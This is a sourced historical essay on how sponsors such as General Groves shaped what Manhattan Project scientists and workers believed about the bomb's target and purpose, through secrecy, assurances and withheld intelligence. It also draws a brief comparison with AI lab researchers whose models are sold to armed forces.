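# How sponsors shaped what weapons scientists and AI researchers believed about the use of their work

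## What does it mean for a sponsor to shape beliefs about use?

Scientists, engineers and factory hands who build a powerful technology seldom decide what it is for. That decision usually belongs to a sponsor, the party that pays for the work and directs it. A sponsor can be a government, an army, a company, or a company and its government customer together. The sponsor is often also the workers' main source of information about the purpose of their work, so it has a chance to influence what they believe about it. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help, during the Second World War. A newer case is researchers at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where those companies supply governments and armed forces. In both cases it is hard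 to tell how much sponsors shaped the workers' beliefs and how much the workers would have believed anyway.

The comparison has limits. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord warns against treating the bomb's history as a close guide to later technologies, partly because no world war is looming and technologies such as AI are not weapons. Sales of AI models to armed forces have reduced the second difference but not removed it. An atomic bomb has one use, while the same AI model can draft a memo or sort intelligence reports for an air force. A physicist who joined the bomb laboratory in 1943 knew that the product would be a weapon, but an AI researcher may finish a model before anyone has decided whether a military will get it.

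### The bomb project in outline

Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, gives the main dates:

- **August to October 1939.** Albert Einstein writes to President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb is conceivable and that Germany may be working on one. Roosevelt sets up a committee to study uranium.
- **July 1941.** A British scientific committee concludes that a bomb is feasible in time to affect the war, which persuades the leading American science administrators.
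- **January 1942.** Roosevelt, now at war with Japan and Germany, approves the effort.
- **September 1942.** The Army puts Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command.
- **December 1942.** Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Roosevelt approves full-scale plants.
- **Spring 1943.** Scientists begin arriving at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the bomb.
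- **April 1945.** Roosevelt dies. Harry Truman, the new President, gets a 45-minute briefing on the project.
- **May 1945.** Germany surrenders.
- **July 1945.** The project tests a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert.
- **August 1945.** American aircraft bomb Hiroshima on the 6th and Nagasaki on the 9th. Japan surrenders on the 14th.

Most of the labour went into making the explosive material. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium, an artificial element that serves the same purpose. Los Alamos turned both into weapons. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, or Met Lab, had worked out how to run a reactor and extract plutonium from it. Most of the organised dissent arose there. Of the roughly $1.8 billion spent by the end of August 1945, about 60 percent went to Oak Ridge,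 20 percent to Hanford and 4 percent to Los Alamos, according to Ord's breakdown.

The Manhattan Project employed far more people in total than at any one time. The historian Alex Wellerstein (Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*) found a peak of 125,310 employees in a once-secret personnel report. Turnover was high, and at Hanford about a fifth of the construction crew was replaced every month. Wellerstein assumed a replacement rate of about 17 percent a month across the whole project, which roughly reproduces the report's total number of hires, then subtracted everyone hired after August 1945. He estimated that about 485,000 people worked on the project, though this may count people twice if they left and came back.

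Scientists were a small share of the Manhattan Project's workforce. No one counted them, so Ord relies on a rough estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, or one to two in every hundred workers. The petitions and memoirs that historians quote come mostly from these scientists, so findings about "the atomic scientists" may not apply to other workers, such as the women who turned dials at Oak Ridge.

### Who answered to whom

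On paper, the chain of command ran from the President to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, then to Groves, and then to the plants and laboratories. Arthur Compton, a physicist, directed the Chicago work. The Met Lab had its own director under Compton. *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, from the American Institute of Physics, lists three in the last two years of the war: Samuel Allison, Joyce Stearns and, from July 1945, Farrington Daniels. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos.

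Groves worked under a small Military Policy Committee. Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, chaired it, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, was his deputy. The other members were senior officers. According to a wartime progress report in the National Security Archive's collection, this committee had charge of making atomic bombs "and of the plans for their use as a weapon". *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) likewise describes Groves as supervising under the general direction of Bush's committee.

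Oppenheimer's authority did not include planning the bomb's use. The *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) made the new director responsible for reaching "the desired goals as outlined by the Military Policy Committee", for maintaining secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, and for keeping Conant and Groves informed. The letter does not cover who would choose a target or how a scientist could raise an opinion about that choice with superiors.

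Groves had more freedom than this hierarchy implies. General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, had formal oversight. But the journalist Stephane Groueff, quoted by the History News Network (a website of historians' essays), called Marshall's contacts with Groves "infrequent" and thought Marshall almost as remote from the work as Roosevelt and Stimson were. For most people on the project, the sponsor was in effect Groves and whoever spoke for him locally.

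By 1945 a few scientists did have a part in planning. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, consulted a Scientific Panel of four physicists: Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Oppenheimer also served on the Target Committee, which recommended cities to bomb, as Wellerstein recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, a general overview. Compton and Oppenheimer could therefore influence the sponsor as advisers, but they were also the people through whom any news of its plans reached a chemist in Chicago or a young physicist at Los Alamos.

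### From AI researcher to government user

Today's chain from researcher to user is longer and looser. A researcher at an AI lab trains or tests a model, with help from engineers and people who label data. The company's leaders decide who may buy access and on what terms. A government agency can buy access directly, or get it through a cloud provider, which runs the model on its own computers, or a defence contractor, which builds the model into software for purposes such as intelligence or logistics. Finally, an analyst or officer types a request.

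In AI, contracts serve some of the purposes that military rank served in the Manhattan Project. A company may insist on red lines, which are uses it says it will not permit, such as fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Or it may accept all-lawful-uses terms, which let the customer do anything with the model that the law allows. Both kinds of terms figured in the military contracts of 2026. But much government work runs on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet, and there the company normally cannot check what the customer does with the model.

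Ignorance of how the work is used can therefore reach much higher up than it did in 1945. Groves knew what every plant was for, but the head of an AI lab may know the contract in detail and still have no record of what an officer asked the model yesterday. When lab heads like this tell their staff how the military uses their work, they may be sincere but have no way to check the claim.

### Intention, statement and belief

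People arguing about whether a sponsor misled its workers tend to conflate what the sponsor intended, what it told the workers, and what the workers believed, though each needs its own evidence.

The intended use is the use that the sponsor plans or permits, as recorded in its own minutes, orders and contracts. Permitted uses count because a company may not want its model in a weapons system and yet sign a contract that allows it. Intentions can also be vague or change. Wellerstein notes that when Roosevelt approved the all-out effort to build atomic bombs in 1942, nobody had yet discussed the specifics of how to use them. A manager who told a recruit that year that no target existed would have been telling the truth, but the statement would have been false by the summer of 1945. A manager who never corrected it would have left the recruit with a false belief, despite never having lied.

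What the sponsor told the workers is a separate question of fact, and documents can sometimes settle it. Groves and Conant allowed Oppenheimer to show the letter of appointment to possible recruits. A scientist who read it learned that the laboratory would develop and manufacture "an instrument of war", but the letter did not name an enemy. Anything the scientist then assumed about the enemy came from somewhere else, perhaps a conversation with Oppenheimer or the newspapers.

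Belief is the hardest of the three to determine. Workers can discount a statement or correctly guess a secret. They can also half-know something and prefer not to ask, in which case it isn't obvious what to record as their belief.

### Four ways to influence a belief

A sponsor can withhold information. In its organised form this is compartmentalization: each worker gets only what the worker's own task requires. It works without a single false sentence, because people fill the gap with whatever guess comes most easily. *Invented example: an engineer improves a program that counts trucks in aerial photographs, and nobody mentions that the customer uses the counts to choose what to bomb.*

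Giving assurances is a more active method. An assurance is a statement by a sponsor or manager about how the work will or will not be used, or about who will have a say. Assurances about consultation are easy to overlook, since they contain no claim about the weapon itself. They matter because a worker who expects a hearing later has less reason to object now. *Invented example: a director promises a team of chemists that the army will ask them before it fires their new gas, knowing that the order to fire has already gone out.*

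A sponsor may also supply a reason for the work, such as an enemy's lead or the lives a weapon will save. This does not tell workers what the use will be. It tells them why some use would be acceptable, and a good enough reason can make the details feel unimportant. The reason may even be true. Influence and deception are different things, and a sponsor who repeats an accurate warning every week is still influencing the people who hear it. *Invented example: a ministry reminds its rocket designers each Monday that the enemy is six months ahead, and goes on doing so after its spies have found no enemy rockets.*

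Then there is control of the channel through which objections travel. If every letter to a minister has to pass through a manager, the manager can delay it, soften it or attach a rebuttal. The obvious effect is on the minister, who never learns that anyone objected. But there is an effect on the workers too, who have to interpret the silence. The petition that scientists at the Met Lab addressed to the President in July 1945 is the famous case of an objection that had to go up such a channel. *Invented example: forty engineers write to a minister, their manager keeps the letter in a drawer until the weapon has shipped, and the engineers conclude that the minister read it and disagreed.*

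### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of influence starts with a sponsor's written plan and a statement from the same weeks in which a manager told the workers something that contradicts it. The dates have to match because intentions change. Even then, the contradiction proves only that the workers received false information. Showing that it changed their minds also requires their own words from the time, in a letter, diary, petition or poll, and preferably some sign that they formed the belief after the statement was made. When a sponsor withheld a fact, there is no statement to compare with the plan, so the test is what the workers did or wrote when they learned it.

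The order of events can also show that a sponsor did not cause a belief. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, helped Einstein draft the letter of 1939 because he and fellow refugees feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By Gosling's account, the government first spent money on the research, $6,000, in February 1940, so no American sponsor can have caused Szilard's fear. A sponsor might still have sustained that fear in other people, and comparing workers can help test this. If workers who heard an assurance and workers who never heard it believed the same thing, the assurance probably had little effect.

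A memoir written decades later is weak evidence on its own, because its author knows how the story ended and has had years to absorb other people's accounts. People on every side also had motives for telling the story a certain way. Wellerstein points out that officials sometimes found it useful to stress the project's continuity with the early research, because fear of the Nazis was easier to justify than what came later. A scientist looking back on Hiroshima, where by Gosling's figures 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945, has an equally good reason to remember having been deceived or having had doubts. Still, a memoir deserves a good deal of weight when it agrees with a document that its author could not have seen.

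Sponsors' records should be read with some suspicion too, since officials also write with later readers in mind. But the bomb project left a large number of these records, and historians have studied them for decades. The equivalent records for AI are mostly recent, and they are held by companies or classified. If an AI lab agreed to one thing with a customer and told its staff another, outsiders will usually learn of it only through a leak, a lawsuit or a published contract. The lack of known contradictions is therefore, for now, poor evidence that there are none.

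## Did the atomic scientists know whom the bomb was for?

Most of the scientists who joined the bomb project early did so because they feared, with good reason, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered nuclear fission in uranium in December 1938. Ord recounts that German officials held a secret meeting on the subject on 29 April 1939, and that a secret project in the war office followed immediately. The fear was still strong in the summer of 1943, when Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate and a leading member of the American project, urged Groves to warn the public that an atomic attack was possible. Groves ignored the suggestion, as Arjun Makhijani recounts in *“Always” the target?* (1995), but Urey would hardly have made it without believing in the danger.

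The scientists wanted an American bomb because they feared a German one, and many of them seem to have assumed that the American bomb would be used on Germany. Makhijani, who runs a research institute on energy and the environment, asked several of them about this in February 1995. Hans Bethe, who had headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, had been "under the impression that Germany was the first target until the German surrender". Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, was sure that in 1944 he and his colleagues had expected the target to be Germany, though they may have moved away from that idea as Germany's defeat approached. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, said that nobody there had thought of using the bomb on Japan. The three men were recalling events from fifty years earlier, and all had some reason to prefer a version in which they had been arming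 against Hitler. But their accounts agree with one another and are consistent with Urey's behaviour in 1943.

### What the planners wrote down

The Military Policy Committee, the small group under Bush that supervised Groves, held the first known discussion of a target on 5 May 1943. According to Groves's summary, the "general view appeared to be" that the best place for the first bomb was a gathering of Japanese warships in the harbour of Truk, a naval base in the Pacific north of New Guinea. General Wilhelm Styer suggested Tokyo. Someone objected that the bomb should land in water too deep for easy salvage, in case it failed to explode. The committee preferred a Japanese target to a German one because the Japanese were less likely to learn anything from a dud.

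Makhijani, Malloy (2007), in *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’*, and Wellerstein (2013), in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, all quote the passage from the project's files in the National Archives, and their versions match, so the wording is not in doubt. It is less clear how much the passage proves. The target was the last item in a long meeting that also dealt with such things as whether Oppenheimer would get an administrative assistant, and the bomb was more than two years away.

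Planners still had Germany in mind after that. In June 1943 Bush tried to interest Roosevelt in possible use against Japan or the Japanese fleet and, by Malloy's account, was frustrated by the conversation. Bush wrote in his note of it that he had tried to explain that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. The "if" suggests that the choice of target was still open seven weeks after the talk of Truk. In July Conant suggested to Bush that the United States might use the bomb in retaliation if the Germans attacked Allied troops with radioactive poisons. Malloy found no other contemporary suggestion of using it on Germany after May 1943.

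Then, on 21 August 1943, the committee reported that if the war went on too long, the Germans might have a usable bomb first, and the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could "destroy the enemy". Makhijani rightly finds this vague as evidence of a plan to bomb Germany. But it is close to the scientists' own view at the time, that Germany would get a bomb and their sponsor, the United States, would need one to answer it.

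Meanwhile, practical work on the bomb increasingly suggested that it would be used in the Pacific. William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of ordnance at Los Alamos, chose the B-29 bomber in the second half of 1943. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the official historians whom Makhijani quotes, took this as a sign that Japan was already the target, since nobody had ever intended the B-29 for Europe. Makhijani adds that the British Lancaster could carry a 22,000-pound bomb, so the B-29's main technical advantage was its range.

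The choice of the B-29 fits a Japanese target, but it could also be because the B-29 was the only American bomber big enough for the weapon. Wellerstein points out that the two older American heavy bombers could not carry it, and guesses that the British Lancaster's bomb bay was too narrow for the plutonium version. National pride also played a part. When Groves mentioned the Lancaster as a fallback in March 1944, General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, insisted on an American aircraft.

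Malloy found that in the autumn of 1943, Oppenheimer, Bethe and John von Neumann calculated what an atomic bomb would do to an enemy fleet. They concluded that a burst in the air would be nearly useless against ships, but an underwater one might damage them up to two miles away. Malloy presumes that these studies followed from the committee's discussion of Truk. Bethe told Makhijani in 1995 that he was "amazed" at the idea of a Japanese fleet as the target, although he had helped work out how to attack a fleet. His surprise could still have been sincere, because Germany had warships too and the same calculations would have applied to them.

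Early in 1944 Parsons gave up the underwater weapon, and Los Alamos concentrated on a bomb that would burst high above the ground. In May Parsons told Groves that the aim was to damage as many "dwellings and factories" as possible beyond repair. This implied attacking cities, particularly Japanese ones, because their buildings were light. According to Malloy, by December 1944 Parsons was undecided only about which Japanese city to hit first. Parsons, who worked at Los Alamos, therefore knew the bomb was for Japan while Bethe and Seaborg, by their own accounts, still thought it was for Germany.

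By then, Roosevelt and the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, had written in a note of 19 September 1944 that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", who were to be warned that the bombardment would continue until they surrendered. Atomic Archive reproduces the note in *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), and Malloy and Makhijani quote the same clause. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the work.) The clause doesn't mention Germany, but Germany was already losing the war and no bomb was ready, so the omission need not reflect any earlier decision.

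The latest and bluntest statement came on 23 April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, when Groves wrote to Stimson that "the target is and was always expected to be Japan." Makhijani quotes this from the project's records in the National Archives. Groves evidently meant it, because he said much the same to an interviewer in about 1963. In that interview, which Wellerstein reproduces, he explained that the war in Germany was likely to end first and that Japanese buildings were easier to destroy. Neither reason appears in the May 1943 passage on targets, which instead discusses the risk that the bomb would fail to explode. If the plan had been fixed from the start, the reasons for it would probably have been more stable. It seems more likely that the preference for Japan hardened gradually and that Groves simplified this history when he wrote "always".

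### What Alsos found

In late 1943 the Americans still knew little about the German programme, so Groves ordered an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out more. Its officers followed the Allied armies through Europe, looking for scientists, laboratories and papers. In Italy they contacted two physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, who said they had done no atomic research for the Germans. According to the Nuclear Museum, the two suspected that a German bomb would take at least a decade.

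Better evidence came from Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university. Alsos arrived in November 1944, as soon as American troops had entered the city. The captured scientists would not talk, according to HistoryNet, but Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific side, found many of their papers. He concluded from them that Germany had not built a bomb and would not do so soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built anything like Oak Ridge or Hanford. Alsos confirmed Goudsmit's conclusion when it captured the remaining sites and scientists at the end of the war. Wellerstein writes that even in 1945 the German work was behind where the Americans had been at the end of 1942.

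British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). They apparently made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. Wellerstein notes that by early 1944 Groves also thought a German bomb "unlikely", though he still treated it as a possibility. That was a defensible position for a general, but it meant that the head of the project now feared the Germans less than many of the people working for it did.

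It is unclear who heard Goudsmit's news, or how soon. The most specific account comes from Groves's biographer, Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Norris says that Groves was finally convinced at the end of November or the beginning of December 1944, and then tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. He adds that Goudsmit probably told some of them after returning. If Norris is right, this is the closest the story comes to deliberate concealment of the German situation. But he cited no document for it there, so his account is an expert's judgement rather than a proven fact.

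The officials who did know went on as before. Makhijani argues that they did so because the project had become too expensive to stop without a result that justified the spending. Members of Congress were already asking what the money was for. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran war mobilisation for Roosevelt, warned the President that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". In a later article, *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (2025), Makhijani goes further, arguing that the Americans sped up the work in December 1944, when the German danger had gone, to have bombs to use before the war ended.

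### Why Joseph Rotblat left

One scientist, Rotblat, later said that he left the project because of the news from Strasbourg. He had come from Warsaw to Liverpool in April 1939 to work under the physicist James Chadwick. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) describes how he went home that August to fetch his wife, Tola, found her too ill to travel, and returned to England alone just before the Germans invaded. She did not survive the war. Chadwick went on to lead the British scientists on the Manhattan Project and arranged for Rotblat, still a Polish citizen, to join them at Los Alamos early in 1944. Rotblat wanted an Allied bomb because he thought it was the only way to stop Hitler from using a German one.

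That reason weakened almost as soon as Rotblat arrived. In a 1998 interview published in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he recalled seeing the size of the American effort and realising that the Germans could hardly match it in wartime. But he thought they might still find a shortcut, so he stayed, unhappily.

In March 1944 Rotblat was living with the Chadwicks, and Groves came to dinner there when he visited the laboratory. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled Groves saying at one of these dinners that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets", who were then fighting Germany on the Allied side. Rotblat vouched for the meaning but not the exact words, and called the remark "a disagreeable shock". Late in 1944 Chadwick mentioned an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days later Rotblat asked to leave the project.

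By Rotblat's account, the authorities did not make it easy for him to leave the project. Chadwick saw a thick security dossier that accused Rotblat of planning to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had to promise not to say why he was leaving. He left before Christmas, and some belongings disappeared on the train journey home.

Several people have questioned this story, partly because Rotblat published it in 1985, forty years after the event. He warned readers that it left out personal matters that were not unimportant. Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, thinks those matters include Tola and the family in Poland. He also thinks Rotblat was in effect pushed out, an argument Wellerstein reports from a talk Brown gave in 2012. In Brown's account, French scientists on the British side of the project wanted to go back to liberated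 Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist. Groves objected, and the dispute strained relations between the British and American governments. It suited Chadwick to remove anyone in the British team who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality.

Brown's more recent article adds another motive for Chadwick, who saw clear advantages for British physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool with his knowledge of American equipment designs. Brown also points out that Rotblat continued for some years to teach nuclear physics to people bound for Britain's own bomb programme. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) describes the papers Rotblat kept as inconsistent with parts of the published account. Brown writes that the departure was "far more complicated" than the 1985 version, "but no less noble".

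The dinner remark is harder to check because Rotblat is the only witness who described it. Norris went through Groves's appointments and found two visits to Los Alamos that March, on the 1st to the 3rd and the 25th to the 29th, so the dinner could have happened. Norris thinks it was more likely during the second visit. Brown finds the remark plausible, as does Wellerstein, though he admits that it sounds a little "too perfect".

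Even if Groves made the remark, Rotblat stayed at Los Alamos for about eight more months and left only after the news about Germany. Norris considers that news the more important cause of his departure, as did Rotblat in later interviews. Hearing that the bomb had another purpose shocked Rotblat, but he could tolerate it while a German bomb was still conceivable. The remark is also hard to reconcile with a strict policy of deceiving the scientists, because Groves, if Rotblat remembered correctly, volunteered over dinner a motive that few of them would have liked.

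Rotblat thought that many of the scientists who stayed simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others believed that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group, in Underwood's summary, agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat also thought that most were content to let other people decide how their work would be used. He was barred from discussing his departure with colleagues at the time, so this is one participant's judgement, not a survey. The scientists he describes could have known that Germany was finished and carried on for other reasons. In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper quotes a harsher version, in which Rotblat compared the work to "an addiction" that people justify afterwards. Cooper sees the same attitude in AI research.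 The article's account of Rotblat's departure leaves out the French dispute and Chadwick's interests.

### Was Germany ever the target?

Makhijani argues that Germany was not the bomb's target, at least from the time anyone discussed targets. His best evidence is that he found no contingency plan for dropping it on German forces, even though planners thought it might be ready in time. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee estimated that a bomb might be ready between the autumn of 1944 and 1 January 1945, early enough to use in Europe, where the Allies expected heavy losses after landing in France. Makhijani infers that the planners had assumed a Japanese target from early on, well before they could have known that Germany would surrender first. Malloy, whose research goes deeper into the Los Alamos files, agrees that American planners "remained focused on Japan" from May 1943.

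But Makhijani's language has grown firmer over the years. In 1995 he called the evidence "fragmentary" and the May 1943 discussion "a blue-sky exercise". In an article on the site of his institute, IEER, he wrote that the committee "ruled out Germany as the first target". By 2025 he was saying that the planners had "de-targeted" Germany at that meeting. All three versions rest on the same document, in which Groves recorded a general view about the first bomb only. It records no decision about a second or third bomb, or about what to do if Germany used one first.

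Wellerstein thinks the conversation at the same meeting was too loose to support big conclusions. He also thinks the project's purpose shifted gradually over late 1943 and 1944, from deterring Germany to striking first. This shift makes some scientists look inconsistent when they were not. Szilard, for example, pressed for the bomb in 1939 and opposed its use in 1945, after the project's aim had changed.

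Groves recalled in an interview of about 1963 that Roosevelt asked him at the end of December 1944, during a German counter-offensive in Belgium, whether he could bomb Germany as well as Japan. Groves objected that there were no B-29s in Europe, that the Germans would try hard to shoot one down and study it, and that using a British plane would make the attack an awkward joint operation. But he promised to bomb Germany if the President wanted it. Wellerstein believes the conversation took place, but suspects that Groves thought of some of these objections later. He thinks the real obstacle was time, since Groves did not expect the first bomb until late July.

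The evidence for the exchange is thin. It comes from Groves, who described it years later, and neither his memorandum of the meeting nor Stimson's diary entry for that day mentions a German target. The story was also useful to Groves. Time reported it as an answer to the charge that Americans had dropped the bomb on Japanese people because they would not have dropped it on white people. Wellerstein has found no evidence of a racial motive in the target discussions, though he does not rule it out. If Roosevelt did ask, he still considered Germany a possible target more than a year and a half after the committee had supposedly excluded it.

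The two readings differ less than they seem to. Makhijani is right that nobody has produced a plan to drop the first bomb on Germany, and that the preference for Japan is on record from the first discussion. But his argument from the missing German plan loses some force because there was little planning for Japan either. According to Malloy, targeting almost disappeared from the agenda in Washington between May 1943 and the spring of 1945. Until that spring, the planners leaned towards Japan as a target and feared Germany, but had not worked out the consequences of either.

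### Deceived, or left uncorrected?

Makhijani had more reason than most to look for an official who told the scientists that Germany would be the target, but he cites none. The letter that Oppenheimer could show to recruits named no enemy. The scientists naturally inferred from the German danger that Germany would be the target, and in 1943 their sponsor believed in that danger too. "Deceived" is the wrong word for that year. The committee kept a tentative preference to itself, but scientists who had read the minutes would still have had reason to worry about a possible German bomb.

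In 1944 the gap widened between how officials and scientists saw the bomb's purpose. Groves came to doubt the German threat, Parsons was designing a weapon for cities, and by the end of the year the Army Air Forces had a unit training to drop it. Bethe and Seaborg still had Germany in mind. By the autumn, failing to correct them was convenient for anyone in authority who knew of their mistake, because the mistake made people work hard. It is hard to say how conscious this failure was, because there are few documents about what officials left unsaid.

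The case for deception is strongest for the months after Strasbourg. If Norris is right, Groves withheld the finding that removed many scientists' original reason for being there, to keep them working. Even this could mislead them only briefly, because the newspapers reported the German collapse daily. By April 1945, Makhijani writes, everyone connected with the project could see that Germany would not be the target. It was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, yet according to the CERN Courier few people there questioned whether to go on.

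An honest announcement in December 1944 would therefore probably not have caused mass resignations. The effect of an announcement in 1943 is harder to judge, and Makhijani himself leaves open how many scientists would have quit. But the scientists clearly lost time to object. Someone who learned in May 1943 that the planners were thinking of Japan would have had more than two years to do so, while someone who assumed until Germany surrendered that it was the target had three months.

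## How much did secrecy keep workers from knowing?

A physicist at Los Alamos who assumed in early 1944 that the bomb was for Germany had no ordinary way to check, because the project discouraged almost every question beyond a person's own job. Questions about targets were far outside most jobs.

### Groves's rule

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes him as saying that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The project's regulations required managers to divide employees into small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss one another's work. Staff also cut up blueprints so that no one could tell the nature of a whole plant, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and split orders for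 raw materials among many suppliers.

Scientists themselves started some of the secrecy that they later complained about. In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States tried to stop their colleagues from publishing on uranium fission, and by 1940 most had agreed. The aim, according to the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) in *Big Science*, was to avoid alerting or helping the Germans. In June 1940, a civilian research committee took charge of the uranium work. It had adopted strict compartmentalization, following the Army and Navy's example. After the Army took over in 1942, it extended compartmentalization from the laboratories to nearly everything else.

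The official reasons for secrecy were to keep the enemy ignorant of the project, to avoid spurring Germany to work faster, and to make the first attack a surprise. Surprise alone is reason enough to hide a target from almost everyone, so Groves's rule would have kept Bethe and Seaborg from learning of the preference for Japan even if no one had wanted to mislead them.

### Policing talk

Employees' badges showed their clearance. Construction workers and others with low clearance generally had red or blue badges. Senior scientists and engineers had white ones and generally knew that the aim was an atomic bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Everyone signed a pledge of silence, and no one could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

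Groves feared that an enemy spy network might reconstruct the project from stray phrases and place names. His security staff therefore campaigned against "loose talk" with billboards, training films, telephone stickers and slips in pay packets. They could not tell machine operators what they were helping to keep secret, so they had to ask for secrecy "largely on faith", as the National Counterintelligence Center puts it. They appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

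President Roosevelt made a similar appeal to the scientists. In a 1943 letter, he asked Groves to thank them for working under "very special restrictions" and to share the letter with the leaders of each important group. He wrote that American science would be equal to "whatever the enemy may be planning". He did not name the enemy in that passage, but a scientist who already feared a German bomb would hardly have thought of Japan.

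In 1943 Groves also placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants. Other agents followed suspects while posing as hotel clerks, tourists or gamblers. Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence had bodyguards almost continuously. One Army investigator distrusted Oppenheimer and proposed that Oppenheimer's bodyguards also monitor him.

The Army's security history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk or leaks from September 1943, and corrective action in more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling secret material. The usual penalty for an employee was a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. One inquiry into Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium 235 led to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.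 The 1,500 cases amount to about three for every thousand people employed, based on Wellerstein's estimate of the workforce. But the count includes only talk that reached the security staff, and some of the people who talked, like the ministers, did not work for the project.

Censors at Los Alamos read the scientists' mail. Richard Feynman, who joined the project as a graduate student and later led a group under Bethe, describes the system in *Los Alamos From Below* (1976). He thought censoring letters inside the United States was illegal, and says the authorities therefore had the scientists "volunteer" to leave their envelopes unsealed. The scientists could write to a senator to complain about how the place was run, but they could not use codes or mention the censorship. When the censors asked Feynman to stop his wife from mentioning it, he wrote to her with the request, and they returned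 his letter, which itself mentioned the censorship.

Workers could not learn much from the newspapers. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, plutonium and several other elements. A few items got through. Late that year several Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that a weapon that "possibly might be the one to end the war" was being made in secret near Oak Ridge. Censors had the story withdrawn before it spread far, but some readers in Tennessee presumably saw it.

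### Who knew what

On 29 September 1945 a reporter at Oak Ridge asked the new Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, how many people had known what they were doing. Patterson did not think anyone could answer. When pressed, he guessed more than a hundred but called this "pure speculation". *General Groves Meets the Press (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012), which includes the transcript, adds that the number must have been quite a bit more than a hundred, since the weapon designers at Los Alamos all knew. Wellerstein began a table of who knew but never finished it.

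Most production and construction workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, workers generally knew only about activity at their own site, and most could not have said exactly what their own plant made. No one counted the workers who didn't know, but staffing figures give a rough idea. Wellerstein puts Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, at a couple of thousand people at most, out of a peak project workforce of about 125,000.

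Feynman found that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium, but not how powerful the bomb would be or how it worked. He says the people below them did not know at all. PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* overstates the secrecy when it says that none of the roughly 100,000 people there knew what they were doing.

The only figures that bear on whether not knowing the purpose of their work bothered workers are the reasons that construction workers at Hanford gave for resigning, which Wellerstein takes from the project's personnel history. Illness accounted for 26 percent of resignations and moving elsewhere for 19 percent. The rest were due to another job, bad working conditions, illness in the family, poor housing, the draft and low wages. These reasons add up to 100 percent, and none of them is secrecy or unease about the purpose of the work. However, a clerk with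 a fixed list of reasons might not have recorded such an answer, and people who did not know they were helping to build a bomb could not have resigned over it.

The scientists who knew what the product was are harder to count. Life magazine guessed in 1945 that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms, according to PBS. That seems low given Ord's estimate of at least 6,000 scientists, although not all of them would have had full clearance. A few thousand seems a reasonable guess.

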